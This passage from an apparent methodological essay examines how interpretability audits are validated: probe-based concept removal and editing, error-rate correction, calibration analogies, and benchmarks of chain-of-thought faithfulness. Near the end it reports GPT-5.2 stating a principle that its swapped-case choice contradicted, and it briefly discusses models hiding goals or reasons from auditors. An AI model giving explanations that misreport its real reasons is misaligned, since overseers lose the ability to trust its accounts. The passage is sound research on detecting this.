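| PGD | counterfactual, non-linear | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| INLP | removal, linear | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | removal, linear | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

AlterRep pushes the activation across the boundaries of a series of linear probes. The three non-linear methods adjust the activation, within a fixed limit, until a non-linear probe predicts the new value. The non-linear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

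Canby and colleagues conclude that removal is much less reliable than counterfactual editing. AlterRep makes its counterfactual edits with the same linear probes that INLP uses for removal, so the difference can't come from how well those probes found the concept. Canby and colleagues suggest that the cause is removal itself. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives a sentence that matches a counterfactual edit, but no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. After removal, the validation probes were therefore applied to activations unlike any they were trained on.

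The scoring rule makes this problem worse. Suppose a removal destroys all information about grammatical number, and the validation probe responds to the unfamiliar activations with confident answers that are right only by chance. Each answer is as far as possible from equal probabilities, so completeness is 0, the same as if the probe could still identify number perfectly. If the probe's probabilities instead matched the label frequencies, with 69.8 per cent of subjects singular, a perfect removal would score only 0.60. The low scores for removal may therefore come partly from the validation probes.

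### A successor that uses the same judge

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, introduced HDMI, which edits activations without a guiding probe. To change "is" to "are", it moves the activation in the direction that raises the model's score for "are" and lowers its score for "is". They scored HDMI with the same formulas and the same kind of validation probes. On the Wikipedia sentences, HDMI's reliability was 0.872 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.774 for AlterRep, and 0.892 for Pythia 70M, compared with 0.488 for AlterRep.

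Without a guiding probe, the edit and the validation probe share one fewer source of error, but they may still share another. Khorasani and colleagues normally edit the final layer, where the activation directly determines the next word. The correct verb agrees with the subject, so a validation probe trained to predict the subject's number may partly detect the model's preference for a singular or plural verb. HDMI changes that preference, so it could score highly on completeness even if the information about the subject stayed the same. Balancing the two nouns doesn't help, because the correlation is between the subject and the verb.

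Canby and colleagues' results suggest that their probe did more than repeat BERT's choice of verb. BERT chose the correct form 98.6 per cent of the time, and the probe identified the subject's number correctly 99.4 per cent of the time. If both figures refer to the same sentences, the probe was right in over half of the cases where BERT preferred the wrong verb. It could still rely heavily on BERT's choice in the other sentences, and nobody has shown whether it follows the subject's number or BERT's choice after an edit.

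Some of the selectivity scores also look suspiciously high. Khorasani and colleagues ran further tests on CausalGym, a collection of grammatical tasks, where the concept to preserve was the type of preposition most recently used. In four of these tasks, every method had a perfect selectivity of 1.000 on both models. This may be because the sentences rarely contain a preposition. Their example, "John walked because", has none. A validation probe could predict "none" for such sentences whatever the edit had done to the activation.

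### The charge of circularity

These problems invite a general objection to checking probes with other probes:

1. Nobody can observe directly whether a network encodes or uses a concept.
2. A probe's reading is therefore evidence only if some other check supports the probe.
3. Every such check is another proxy of the same kind.
4. A proxy that nobody has validated can't support another proxy.
5. Therefore, no probe's reading is evidence about what a network encodes or uses.

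Premise 1 is true of BERT and of most networks that learned a task from data. The exceptions are networks in which researchers have planted a known mechanism.

Premise 2 is reasonable if "support" can be partial. An auditor can learn something from a probe without knowing exactly how accurate it is. A control task or a test on negated sentences can expose a bad probe without measuring how good the others are.

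Premise 3 is false, because researchers can observe a network's inputs and outputs without a probe. Canby and colleagues also passed the edited activations to BERT's last step. With AlterRep, BERT's accuracy fell from 98.6 per cent to nearly zero at most settings. Random damage should have left many of the verbs correct, so the edit must have reversed BERT's preference. This is a different kind of evidence from a validation probe's reading, but it is weakened by the fact that such an edit can change an output through a route the network doesn't normally use.

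The argument depends on premise 4. Suppose a concept is as likely to be present as absent, and two checks each detect it 80 per cent of the time when it is present and 30 per cent of the time when it isn't. One positive result raises the probability that the concept is present to 73 per cent. If the checks make their errors independently, a second positive result raises it to 88 per cent. If they always make the same errors, it stays at 73 per cent. Two imperfect checks can therefore support each other, provided that each is better than chance and their errors differ.

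So the conclusion doesn't follow, but agreement between two probes is still weak evidence unless an auditor can give some reason to think they would go wrong in different cases.

### When two checks share an error

The small network that chooses between "is" and "are" shows how a check can fail completely. When most masculine examples were singular and most feminine ones were plural, the difference of averages gave the skewed direction (1, 4)/√17 for gender.

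Suppose an experimenter removes this direction, then trains a validation probe in the same way on new examples with the same skew. The probe finds the same direction. Every edited activation is zero along it, so the probe gives both genders a probability of one half, and completeness is a perfect 1. But the four subjects still have four different activations, and a non-linear probe could read gender from them without error. Using separate examples doesn't help, because they have the same skew as the original ones.

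A validation probe trained on balanced examples would use only h2, the entry for gender. After the removal, h2 is −0.12 or −0.35 for singular subjects and +0.12 or +0.35 for plural ones. The probe's output would lean towards "feminine" for singular subjects and "masculine" for plural ones, which would show the experimenter that the removal had mixed up the two concepts. For this reason, Canby and colleagues' decision to remove the correlation matters more than their use of separate data.

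Balancing only works for properties the experimenter has thought of. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model studied on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to these people could represent the profession or the gender. Even if many probes trained on the same data indicated "doctor", that interpretation would be no more likely than "male". Testing the neuron on a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor would be more useful than training another probe.

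Measurement in physics has the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* discusses an example from Allan Franklin and colleagues, in which a scientist uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. The test seems circular because the thermometer works by expansion. The scientist can address this by first comparing it with a constant-volume gas thermometer, which measures pressure. This comparison can support the mercury thermometer's readings without assuming that objects expand when heated.

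### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins doubted that such comparisons can settle a serious dispute. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* summarises his main example. In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber announced that a large aluminium bar was picking up gravitational waves about seven times a day. Six other experiments found nothing. Weber criticised all six, and his own critics found fault with five.

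Collins called the difficulty the experimenter's regress. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector. But they can only tell whether a detector is good by checking that it gives the right result, which depends on whether the waves are there. Collins found that physicists also judged the experiments by things like the experimenters' reputation and personality. Feiten points out that this doesn't show the physicists lacked scientific grounds for a decision.

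Some of Weber's critics tried to break the regress by calibrating the detectors. They gave their bars small electrostatic pulses of known strength and persuaded Weber to do the same. The results suggested that their detectors were at least as sensitive as Weber's. Collins replied that this works only if the pulse resembles a gravitational wave closely enough. One physicist objected that a pulse acts on one end of the bar, while a wave acts on all of it. In Collins's view, the calibration could settle the matter only because the physicists agreed on how to interpret it. Franklin disagreed, arguing that calibration lets physicists validate a result independently of how they interpret it (described in Perovic, 2017, *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*).

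Probes depend on the same assumption, since high accuracy on a substitute is useful only if the probe responds the same way to the real target. Researchers calibrate deception probes on simple false statements or instructed role-play, hoping that a model's real lies will look similar. Canby and colleagues trained their validation probes on natural activations, then used them to judge edited ones.

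Another criticism of Weber avoids the regress. According to an article in Nautilus, the dispute included data that detectors had recorded four hours apart. An analysis that finds simultaneous signals in such data is flawed, whether or not gravitational waves exist. An auditor can run similar tests by looking for a concept where it can't be, for example in an untrained network, or by searching a model's activations for names taken from unrelated questions. A positive result would discredit the method even though nobody knows the right answer for the real cases.

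### How thermometers earned trust

*Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, explains why scientists had difficulty learning to measure temperature before they had a reliable thermometer. A scientist wants to know a quantity X, such as temperature, but can observe only Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. Inferring X from Y requires a rule X = f(Y), but testing that rule requires already knowing X. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, one filled with alcohol read 44°C and one filled with water read 26°C, although all three agreed at 0 and 100. For an auditor, Y is a probe's score and X is what the network encodes.

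In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, as they must if the type is accurate. Granados Mateo reports in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures. Changing the density of the air in an air thermometer shifted its reading by only about 0.3°C, so Regnault chose air thermometers.

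Regnault even used a mercury thermometer inside the air thermometer, to correct for the small amount of air in its connecting tubes. According to the NYU notes, this was acceptable because so little air was involved that errors in its temperature hardly affected the result, and because mercury thermometers worked well in the range where Regnault needed them. A flawed instrument can help validate a better one if its flaws have little influence on the comparison.

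Auditors can apply Regnault's test to probes by training several for the same concept with different prompts, topics or datasets, then comparing their readings of the same activations. Some truth probes fail this test badly. For example, Jayabahu's two probes agreed on conversations with allies but gave nearly opposite rankings on conversations with rivals. This disagreement shows that the two probes can't both be measuring the same thing, even if auditors don't know which one measures truth.

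Passing the test proves less. The NYU notes point out that several types of thermometer might each have been consistent while disagreeing with the others. Probes trained on the same biased labels can also agree with each other and be wrong, so it matters what the experimenter varies between the probes.

Instruments that work in different ways give stronger support when they agree. Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, a thermocouple and alcohol thermometers. None of these was beyond doubt at such low temperatures, but they all gave values around −40°C. Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration, in which scientists start with standards they know to be imperfect, use them to build better ones, and then correct the originals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, the circularity isn't vicious, because scientists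 refine the concept of temperature and the ways of measuring it together.

Isaac (2019) argues in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* that such convergence can reveal objective facts. Early in the twentieth century, physicists estimated the number of particles in a mole of a substance from the random motion of tiny grains, the charge of the electron and the blue of the sky, among other things. These methods relied on different theories but gave similar numbers. Isaac argues that the agreement supports the number, which none of the methods assumed, but doesn't support the existence of particles in the same way, because they all assumed that particles exist.

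If a linear probe, a CAV and a linear removal all identify the same direction, their agreement may support a claim about where the labelled examples differ. It doesn't test whether the labels mark the right concept or whether the network stores that concept linearly, because all three methods assume both.

Isaac's argument also concerns numerical measurement and explicitly excludes methods that only sort things into categories. Two unrelated methods are unlikely to produce the same number to several digits. But if two unrelated audits each approve 60 per cent of explanations at random, they will agree on about 52 per cent. Agreement on whether a concept is present is therefore much weaker evidence, and an auditor should compare the agreement rate with the rate expected by chance.

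### Stating what a score is supposed to show

Psychologists have long had to justify measurements of things they can't observe, such as intelligence. One approach, associated with Michael Kane, treats validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score, so the same test can support one conclusion but not another. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts this approach to tests of machine learning models. The researcher states the intended conclusion, lists the conditions under which it would follow from the score, gathers evidence for and against those conditions, and narrows the conclusion to fit the evidence.

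Applied to AlterRep, the intended conclusion might be that the edit changed BERT's encoding of the subject's number and little else. This requires at least three conditions:

- **The right concept.** The validation probe reads the subject's number, and not mainly the preference for a singular or plural verb.
- **Edited activations.** The probe works as well on edited activations as on natural ones.
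- **Other concepts.** The number of the preceding noun is a good stand-in for everything else the edit might have changed.

The probe's high accuracy on natural sentences gives some support to the first condition. There is no direct evidence for the second, and a single noun is a very small sample for the third. This evidence fits a narrower conclusion than the original, namely that AlterRep reversed BERT's preferred verb and the validation probe's reading of the subject, and disturbed the reading of one other noun less than the other counterfactual methods did. The narrower conclusion is still useful, and it shows what a further experiment would need to test.

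### The cost of unknown error rates

Suppose an audit judges 62 per cent of a model's explanations to be faithful. How many really are depends on two rates. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of faithful explanations that pass the audit, and specificity, Sp, is the share of unfaithful ones that fail it. If p is the true share of faithful explanations, the share q that pass includes the faithful ones that the audit recognises and the unfaithful ones that it misses:

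q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

q = (1 − Sp) + p(Se + Sp − 1)

Solving for p then gives the corrected share:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the true share is 0.32/0.6, or about 53 per cent. If the two rates are exchanged, it is 0.52/0.6, or about 87 per cent. The table shows what happens to 1,000 explanations in each case:

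| Sensitivity | Specificity | Faithful | Faithful and pass | Unfaithful but pass | Total passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 533 | 480 | 140 | 620 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 867 | 607 | 13 | 620 |

The difference also affects individual verdicts. In the first case, about 77 per cent of the explanations that pass are faithful, compared with 98 per cent in the second. An auditor who knew only that both rates were between 0.7 and 0.9 could conclude only that between 53 and 87 per cent of all the explanations were faithful.

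A larger sample of explanations would reduce the random error in q but wouldn't narrow this range. The formula magnifies that random error by 1/(Se + Sp − 1). With 200 explanations, the standard error of q is about 3.4 percentage points, and that of the corrected share is about 5.7 points even if the auditor knows both error rates exactly. If Se + Sp = 1, faithful and unfaithful explanations pass equally often, so no correction is possible.

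One way to find an audit's error rates is to run it on explanations whose faithfulness is already known. Another is to calculate them from how often several audits agree. Two audits aren't enough, because their four combinations of pass and fail give only three independent frequencies, and there are five unknowns: the share of explanations that are faithful and two error rates for each audit. Three audits give seven frequencies and seven unknowns, so a solution is generally possible if the audits are better than chance and their errors are independent. But solving for the unknowns uses all seven frequencies, which leaves none to test whether the errors are independent. If the three audits use similar probes trained on similar labels, the calculation will count their shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

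### Ranking models with an imperfect proxy

A common defence of imperfect proxies is that they can still show which of two models is more faithful, or whether a model has improved. The equation for q shows that this is true if the error rates are the same for both models and Se + Sp is greater than 1. The model with more faithful explanations will then have the higher pass rate, though the measured difference will be smaller than the true one. If Se and Sp are 0.9 and 0.7, a true difference of 10 points becomes a measured difference of 6.

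If the audit's error rates differ between models, it can rank the less faithful model higher. Suppose 60 per cent of model A's explanations are faithful and 50 per cent of model B's are. If the audit has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 for A, but 0.9 and 0.7 for B, then 46 per cent of A's explanations will pass and 60 per cent of B's. Error rates could easily differ like this when each model describes its own activations, as in NeuroFaith's two-hop experiment.

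The same condition applies to changes over time. A rising score may be misleading if training alters what the audit measures other than by improving the explanations, as Bazzani and Mossing found with the reconstruction scores of natural language autoencoders.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give an encouraging example from ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. When researchers recreated its test set, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new version, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better more strongly than claims about how often they will be wrong. However, those researchers could check the ranking on new photographs labelled by people, while an auditor of explanations has no such labels for what a network used.

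Canby and colleagues' ranking passed a similar but weaker test. When they replaced the non-linear validation probes with linear ones, the order of the methods stayed much the same in each layer, although the removals became more complete and AlterRep less selective. This suggests that the order doesn't depend on the type of validation probe. But both types were trained only on natural activations. If they are less accurate on removals than on counterfactual edits, as Canby and colleagues suspect, rankings between the two groups of methods are unreliable. Rankings within a group, such as INLP against RLACE, are safer. HDMI's lead over AlterRep is harder to trust, because HDMI acts directly on the choice of verb, and the validation probe may be detecting that choice rather than the subject's number.

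## Testing audits against known mechanisms and predicted behaviour

To measure an audit's error rates, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they can establish without reading activations again. They can build the network themselves so that they know its mechanism, change the prompt to see whether the answer changes, or test whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour on other inputs.

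### Networks compiled from a program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One example program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a c x", it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network's activations have 14 entries, and the compiler labels each one. Twelve describe the input, mainly the tokens and their positions. One layer writes a 1 into the thirteenth entry if the token is "x", and a later layer averages these values and writes the fraction into the fourteenth.

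An auditor can check explanations of this network against its known program. Separate entries mark the tokens "a" and "c", so a probe can tell them apart perfectly, but the program treats every token other than "x" alike. An explanation based on the difference between "a" and "c" is therefore false, and approving it would be a false positive. The network also stores "x" twice, in the input entries and in the thirteenth entry, and stops using the first copy once it has written the second. If an auditor deleted only the first copy after that point, the output would stay the same. The auditor might then reject the true explanation that the network counts "x", which would be a false negative.

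To measure error rates, an experimenter would run the audit on many true and false explanations of many such networks. Suppose 90 of 100 true explanations and 30 of 100 false ones pass. The false-negative rate is then 10 per cent and the false-positive rate 30 per cent, so the correction formula would use a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The false explanations should name concepts that the network stores but doesn't use. If they named absent concepts, even an audit that checked only for decodability would reject them and look reliable. Lindner and colleagues suggested testing probes on compiled networks but did not do so.

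Compiled networks differ from ordinary ones in that most of their weights are zero and every variable has its own entries. Lindner and colleagues compressed the networks' activations to make them more realistic. The program that counts "x" worked as well with 6 entries as with 14. A compressed network for sorting numbers was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled network used a separate entry for each position. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the mechanism exactly.

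### Networks trained to follow a given structure

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains networks to follow a known program instead of compiling them from it. Of its 86 small transformers, 85 follow Tracr programs, and one follows a simplified version of the mechanism that earlier researchers proposed for the task with Mary and John.

The training assigns each step of the program to a component of the network, such as an attention head or an MLP. It then uses interchange interventions, which copy a component's activation from one input to another. The network is penalised in three cases:

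- Its ordinary answer is wrong.
- Swapping an assigned component doesn't have the effect that swapping the corresponding step has in the program.
- Swapping an unassigned component changes the answer.

The third penalty is new. Networks trained without it passed the test on the assigned components even though other components also affected the output. Adding the penalty meant that swapping those other components had little effect. Replacing their activations with zeros still sometimes changed the output, so the known mechanism may be incomplete, although many researchers consider this method unreliable.

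The researchers used 16 of the networks to compare five methods that search for the connections a network relies on. A false positive is a connection that a method keeps even though it is outside the known mechanism, and a false negative is one inside the mechanism that the method drops. ACDC significantly outperformed subnetwork probing, with a p-value of about 0.0004. An earlier comparison, which relied partly on mechanisms worked out by hand, had found no significant difference between the two. Testing on known mechanisms can therefore reveal differences between methods that are missed when the reference answers are less certain.

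These experiments did not test concept probes. The known mechanism specifies which component carries out each step, but not which direction in that component's activations represents a concept, so we can't yet use it to check whether a probe has found the right direction. The researchers suggest training future networks with mechanisms that also specify these directions.

Error rates measured on such networks may be lower or higher than those on ordinary models. Each network performs one task and probably stores little else, so it contains few unused concepts that an audit could approve by mistake. A language model stores far more, so an audit's false-positive rate could be much higher there. The way the networks are trained can also make some methods do worse. The InterpBench networks had very small gradients, which may explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. The gradients were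 possibly small because the researchers trained the networks until they passed every swap in the validation data. TCAV also relies on gradients, so it could do badly for the same reason. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

### Labels for what influenced an answer

Researchers can also find out what influenced an ordinary model by changing the prompt and sampling many answers. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks for testing methods of interpreting chain of thought. They set four criteria for a good task:

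- **Objective.** Someone else could generate the labels again and get roughly the same ones. Since a model may answer the same question differently each time, most labels come from many samples.
- **Nontrivial.** A language model that reads the reasoning doesn't already solve the task on new kinds of data.
- **Tractable.** A perfect method could in principle succeed.
- **Free of confounders.** A method can't succeed by using a shortcut, such as the length of the text.

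Most of the tasks involve working out what the model will do next or how one response compares with its usual ones. Only two have labels for what influenced the answer. In one, the model judges whether the writer of an online post behaved badly, and in some prompts the user first states an opinion. The researchers sampled 50 responses with the opinion and 50 without it. If the opinion raised agreement by more than 30 percentage points, they labelled the responses that agreed with it as influenced. If it raised agreement by less than 5 points, they labelled the responses that gave the model's usual answer as independent. In the other task, the prompt says that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. When a question has a correct answer, the professor always favours it, so a method can't succeed by checking whether the model was right.

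The labels are objective but less certain for single responses. Suppose 15 per cent of a model's responses agree with the user's opinion before the user states it, and 45 per cent agree afterwards. About a third of the responses that agree afterwards would probably have given the same answer anyway. Ivanova and colleagues adjust their scores for such cases.

The main score is sensitivity multiplied by specificity, so random guessing scores 0.25. On the user's opinion, a linear probe scored 0.809, and GPT-5.2, shown the reasoning and a few labelled examples, scored 0.825. Both fell to about chance when the questions changed from moral judgements to whether a comment was sarcastic. On the professor's hint, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 on the original kind of question, and an attention probe scored 0.60. On everyday physical problems, the attention probe scored 0.67, while GPT-5.2 without examples fell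 to 0.46.

No method was best on every task. Probes did much better than GPT-5.2 at predicting when the model would stop reasoning, while GPT-5.2 did better than most other methods at recognising unusually long or short reasoning. Probes and a classifier based on word frequencies did slightly better than the other methods on average, but there were only seven tasks.

For an audit, the drop on new questions is the more important result. Much of it came from thresholds that suited only the original questions. An auditor who had measured a probe's sensitivity and specificity on moral judgements would therefore have had the wrong figures for sarcasm, even though the model and the type of influence were the same. Influenced responses also tended to come from questions on which the model was unsure, so a probe could predict the label by detecting uncertainty instead of influence. A baseline that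 used only this uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.83.

An influence label doesn't show whether the written reasoning is faithful either. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* finds that a hint can affect the answer through written reasoning that never mentions it. The reasoning then omits a cause of the answer but still contributes to it. A benchmark with influence labels can therefore test whether an audit detects a hint's influence, but not whether it judges the rest of the explanation correctly.

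### Telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create pairs of explanations in which one should be faithful and the other should not. They edit a model in two ways so that both versions give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one version learns that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer, so both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation that Rihanna is a researcher should be faithful to the first version but not to the second.

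A metric's diagnosticity is how often it gives the faithful explanation the higher score:

D = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) / (all pairs)

Random scores would give 0.5. The table shows results for three of the four tasks, with Qwen 2.5 7B first and Gemma 2 9B second. The first four metrics edit the written reasoning and measure how much the model's answer changes. The fifth, CC-SHAP, compares the parts of the input that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation.

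| Metric | Checking facts | Counting objects | Reasoning in several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Replacing it with ellipses | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing it | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

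Only paraphrasing scored above 0.5 in all eight of its results across the four tasks, and only five of those scores were significantly above 0.5. No metric scored significantly above 0.5 on multi-step reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with ellipses was the best metric for fact-checking in Qwen and the worst in Gemma, so validating it on Qwen alone would have badly misled someone using it on Gemma.

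Metrics that give only a yes or a no scored close to zero because they usually rated both explanations the same, and diagnosticity counts a tie as a failure. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a metric rated unfaithful explanations higher. On Qwen's fact-checking, Zaman and Srivastava found a diagnosticity of 0.008 for a yes-or-no version of the ellipsis metric and 0.824 for a version that measured changes in probability.

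These scores depend on whether the edits worked. In the main experiments, the researchers edited the models by putting the new facts in the prompt. They checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to its supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. The models nearly always did so for fact-checking, but less than half the time for the fourth task, analogies. If half of the labels in a task were wrong, even a perfect metric would score only 0.5, so the scores for analogies are hard to interpret.

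An auditor could test probes on the same pairs, but would have to edit the weights instead of the prompt. If the prompt includes the statement that Rihanna is a researcher, a probe could detect "researcher" in the activations, and the auditor would approve the right explanation even if the model hadn't used the new fact. Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks by editing the weights. Diagnosticity was lower, but the results correlated with the original ones at 0.90 to 0.96.

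### Whether the metrics agree

If several metrics measure faithfulness, training a model to do better on one should also improve its scores on the others. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models and two sets of questions. They sampled several chains of thought for each question, ranked them with one metric, and trained the model on the best ones, in some runs contrasting them with the worst. They then scored the trained model with six metrics.

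Five of the metrics are in the table above. The sixth tests whether the model's answer changes after it unlearns the knowledge in a reasoning step. Training on this metric improved the others in 47 of 55 cases. Training on one of the four metrics that edit the reasoning improved another of those four in only 96 of 144 cases, compared with about 72 expected by chance.

Training models to change their answers after an added mistake lowered their paraphrasing scores in 8 of 12 cases. This makes some sense, because a model scores well on paraphrasing if its answer stays the same when the text changes, but on the other three metrics if its answer changes. A model that became more sensitive to any edit would score better on those three and worse on paraphrasing, without its explanations becoming more faithful.

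Sun and colleagues don't claim that any of the metrics is valid. In the examples they examined, the gains that several metrics shared came mostly from reasoning that better matched the final answer. A better match is desirable, but a justification written after the model had settled on its answer could also match it perfectly, so agreement between the metrics is limited evidence of faithfulness. Because the metrics also disagree, an auditor can't substitute one for another.

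### Predicting what the model will do

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's details, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains the decision. A second model, the predictor, is given the patient's details and the decision, and predicts what the first model will decide for another patient who differs in at most two details. It makes this prediction once with the explanation and once without.

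If A₁ is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation and A₀ its accuracy without it, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For example, if an explanation raises prediction accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent, meaning that the explanation eliminated 30 per cent of the errors. A negative score means that the explanation made prediction worse.

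Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with an NSG between 11 and 37 per cent. Larger Qwen models had higher scores, but size made no clear difference among the GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The average NSG was 42.8 per cent for predicting diabetes and 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

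Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. This contradicted the principle it had stated, and the researchers could detect the contradiction without reading the model's activations.

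Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently each time. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent using the explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0 and 34.9 per cent. Most of the shortfall therefore has other causes, which could include the predictors' failure to use the explanations well.

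### Predicting behaviour without describing the process

An explanation can predict what a system does without describing how it does it. The philosopher Carl Craver, quoted in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026), gives the example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can reproduce people's skill at multiplication although most people don't multiply that way. Language models may make the problem worse. In *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues point out that many faithfulness tests assume a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. They argue that this assumption fails for language models because a missing comma can change their answers.

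Mayne and colleagues' own results give the objection some support. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer but had no access to the process that produced the original answer. These substitute explanations achieved an average NSG of 28.0 to 33.2 per cent, depending on the family of the model being predicted, compared with 30.2 to 35.9 per cent for the models' own explanations. Mayne and colleagues take the consistent difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes provided about nine tenths of the gain. They may have been accurate, since different models could use similar criteria, but most of the gain doesn't require access to the original process.

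The predictor may also rely on its own knowledge. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models acting as predictors can bypass the explanation. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, make a similar point about familiar tabular tasks, the kind Mayne and colleagues mainly used. A predictor that knows which patients tend to have heart disease may predict a competent model's answers without learning anything about that model. NSG reduces this problem by subtracting the predictor's accuracy without an explanation, but an explanation could still remind the predictor of relevant medical facts that the model being explained never used.

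Kim, Mun and colleagues therefore tested explanations of three game-playing agents trained to pursue different goals, such as finding diamonds or avoiding attacks. General knowledge of the game isn't enough to predict what each agent will do. In their method, a language model splits an explanation into claims, changes the state of the game and checks whether the agent acts as each claim implies. Explanations revised using these checks predicted 46 per cent of the agents' actions in the test, compared with 20 per cent for the best alternative. The test also involved changing the game's state and running the agent, which favoured a method that had already checked claims in the same way.

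The best reply to the objection is to test predictions on which rival explanations disagree. For example, in the small network that chooses between "is" and "are", testing "the waitress" shows that the explanation based on gender is false, while testing "the waiter" or "the waitresses" doesn't. Craver's sticks would also look less like a person if the test compared their mistakes and timing with a person's. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats this kind of prediction as a special case of faithfulness, in which the observer is a person or a language model.

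Mayne and colleagues chose related questions from real data to keep them realistic, and allowed two details to change to test how concepts interact. These choices make it harder to identify the concept responsible. If two details usually change together, an explanation that names the wrong one may still predict the model's answers well. An auditor who wants to know whether a model used a patient's age also needs pairs of questions that differ only in age. If the answer reliably changes, the model used information about age, whatever form that information took inside it.

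Behaviour on such pairs can't show where the model represents age or how it uses that representation. The two sorting networks had almost the same outputs but different activations, so an explanation of one could predict the other's answers while misdescribing its mechanism. Prediction is also harder to use for a concept such as a hidden goal, because an auditor may not know how to change the prompt to reveal it. Mayne and colleagues studied models with no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and they leave open whether their results would hold for a model that was trying to hide its reasons.
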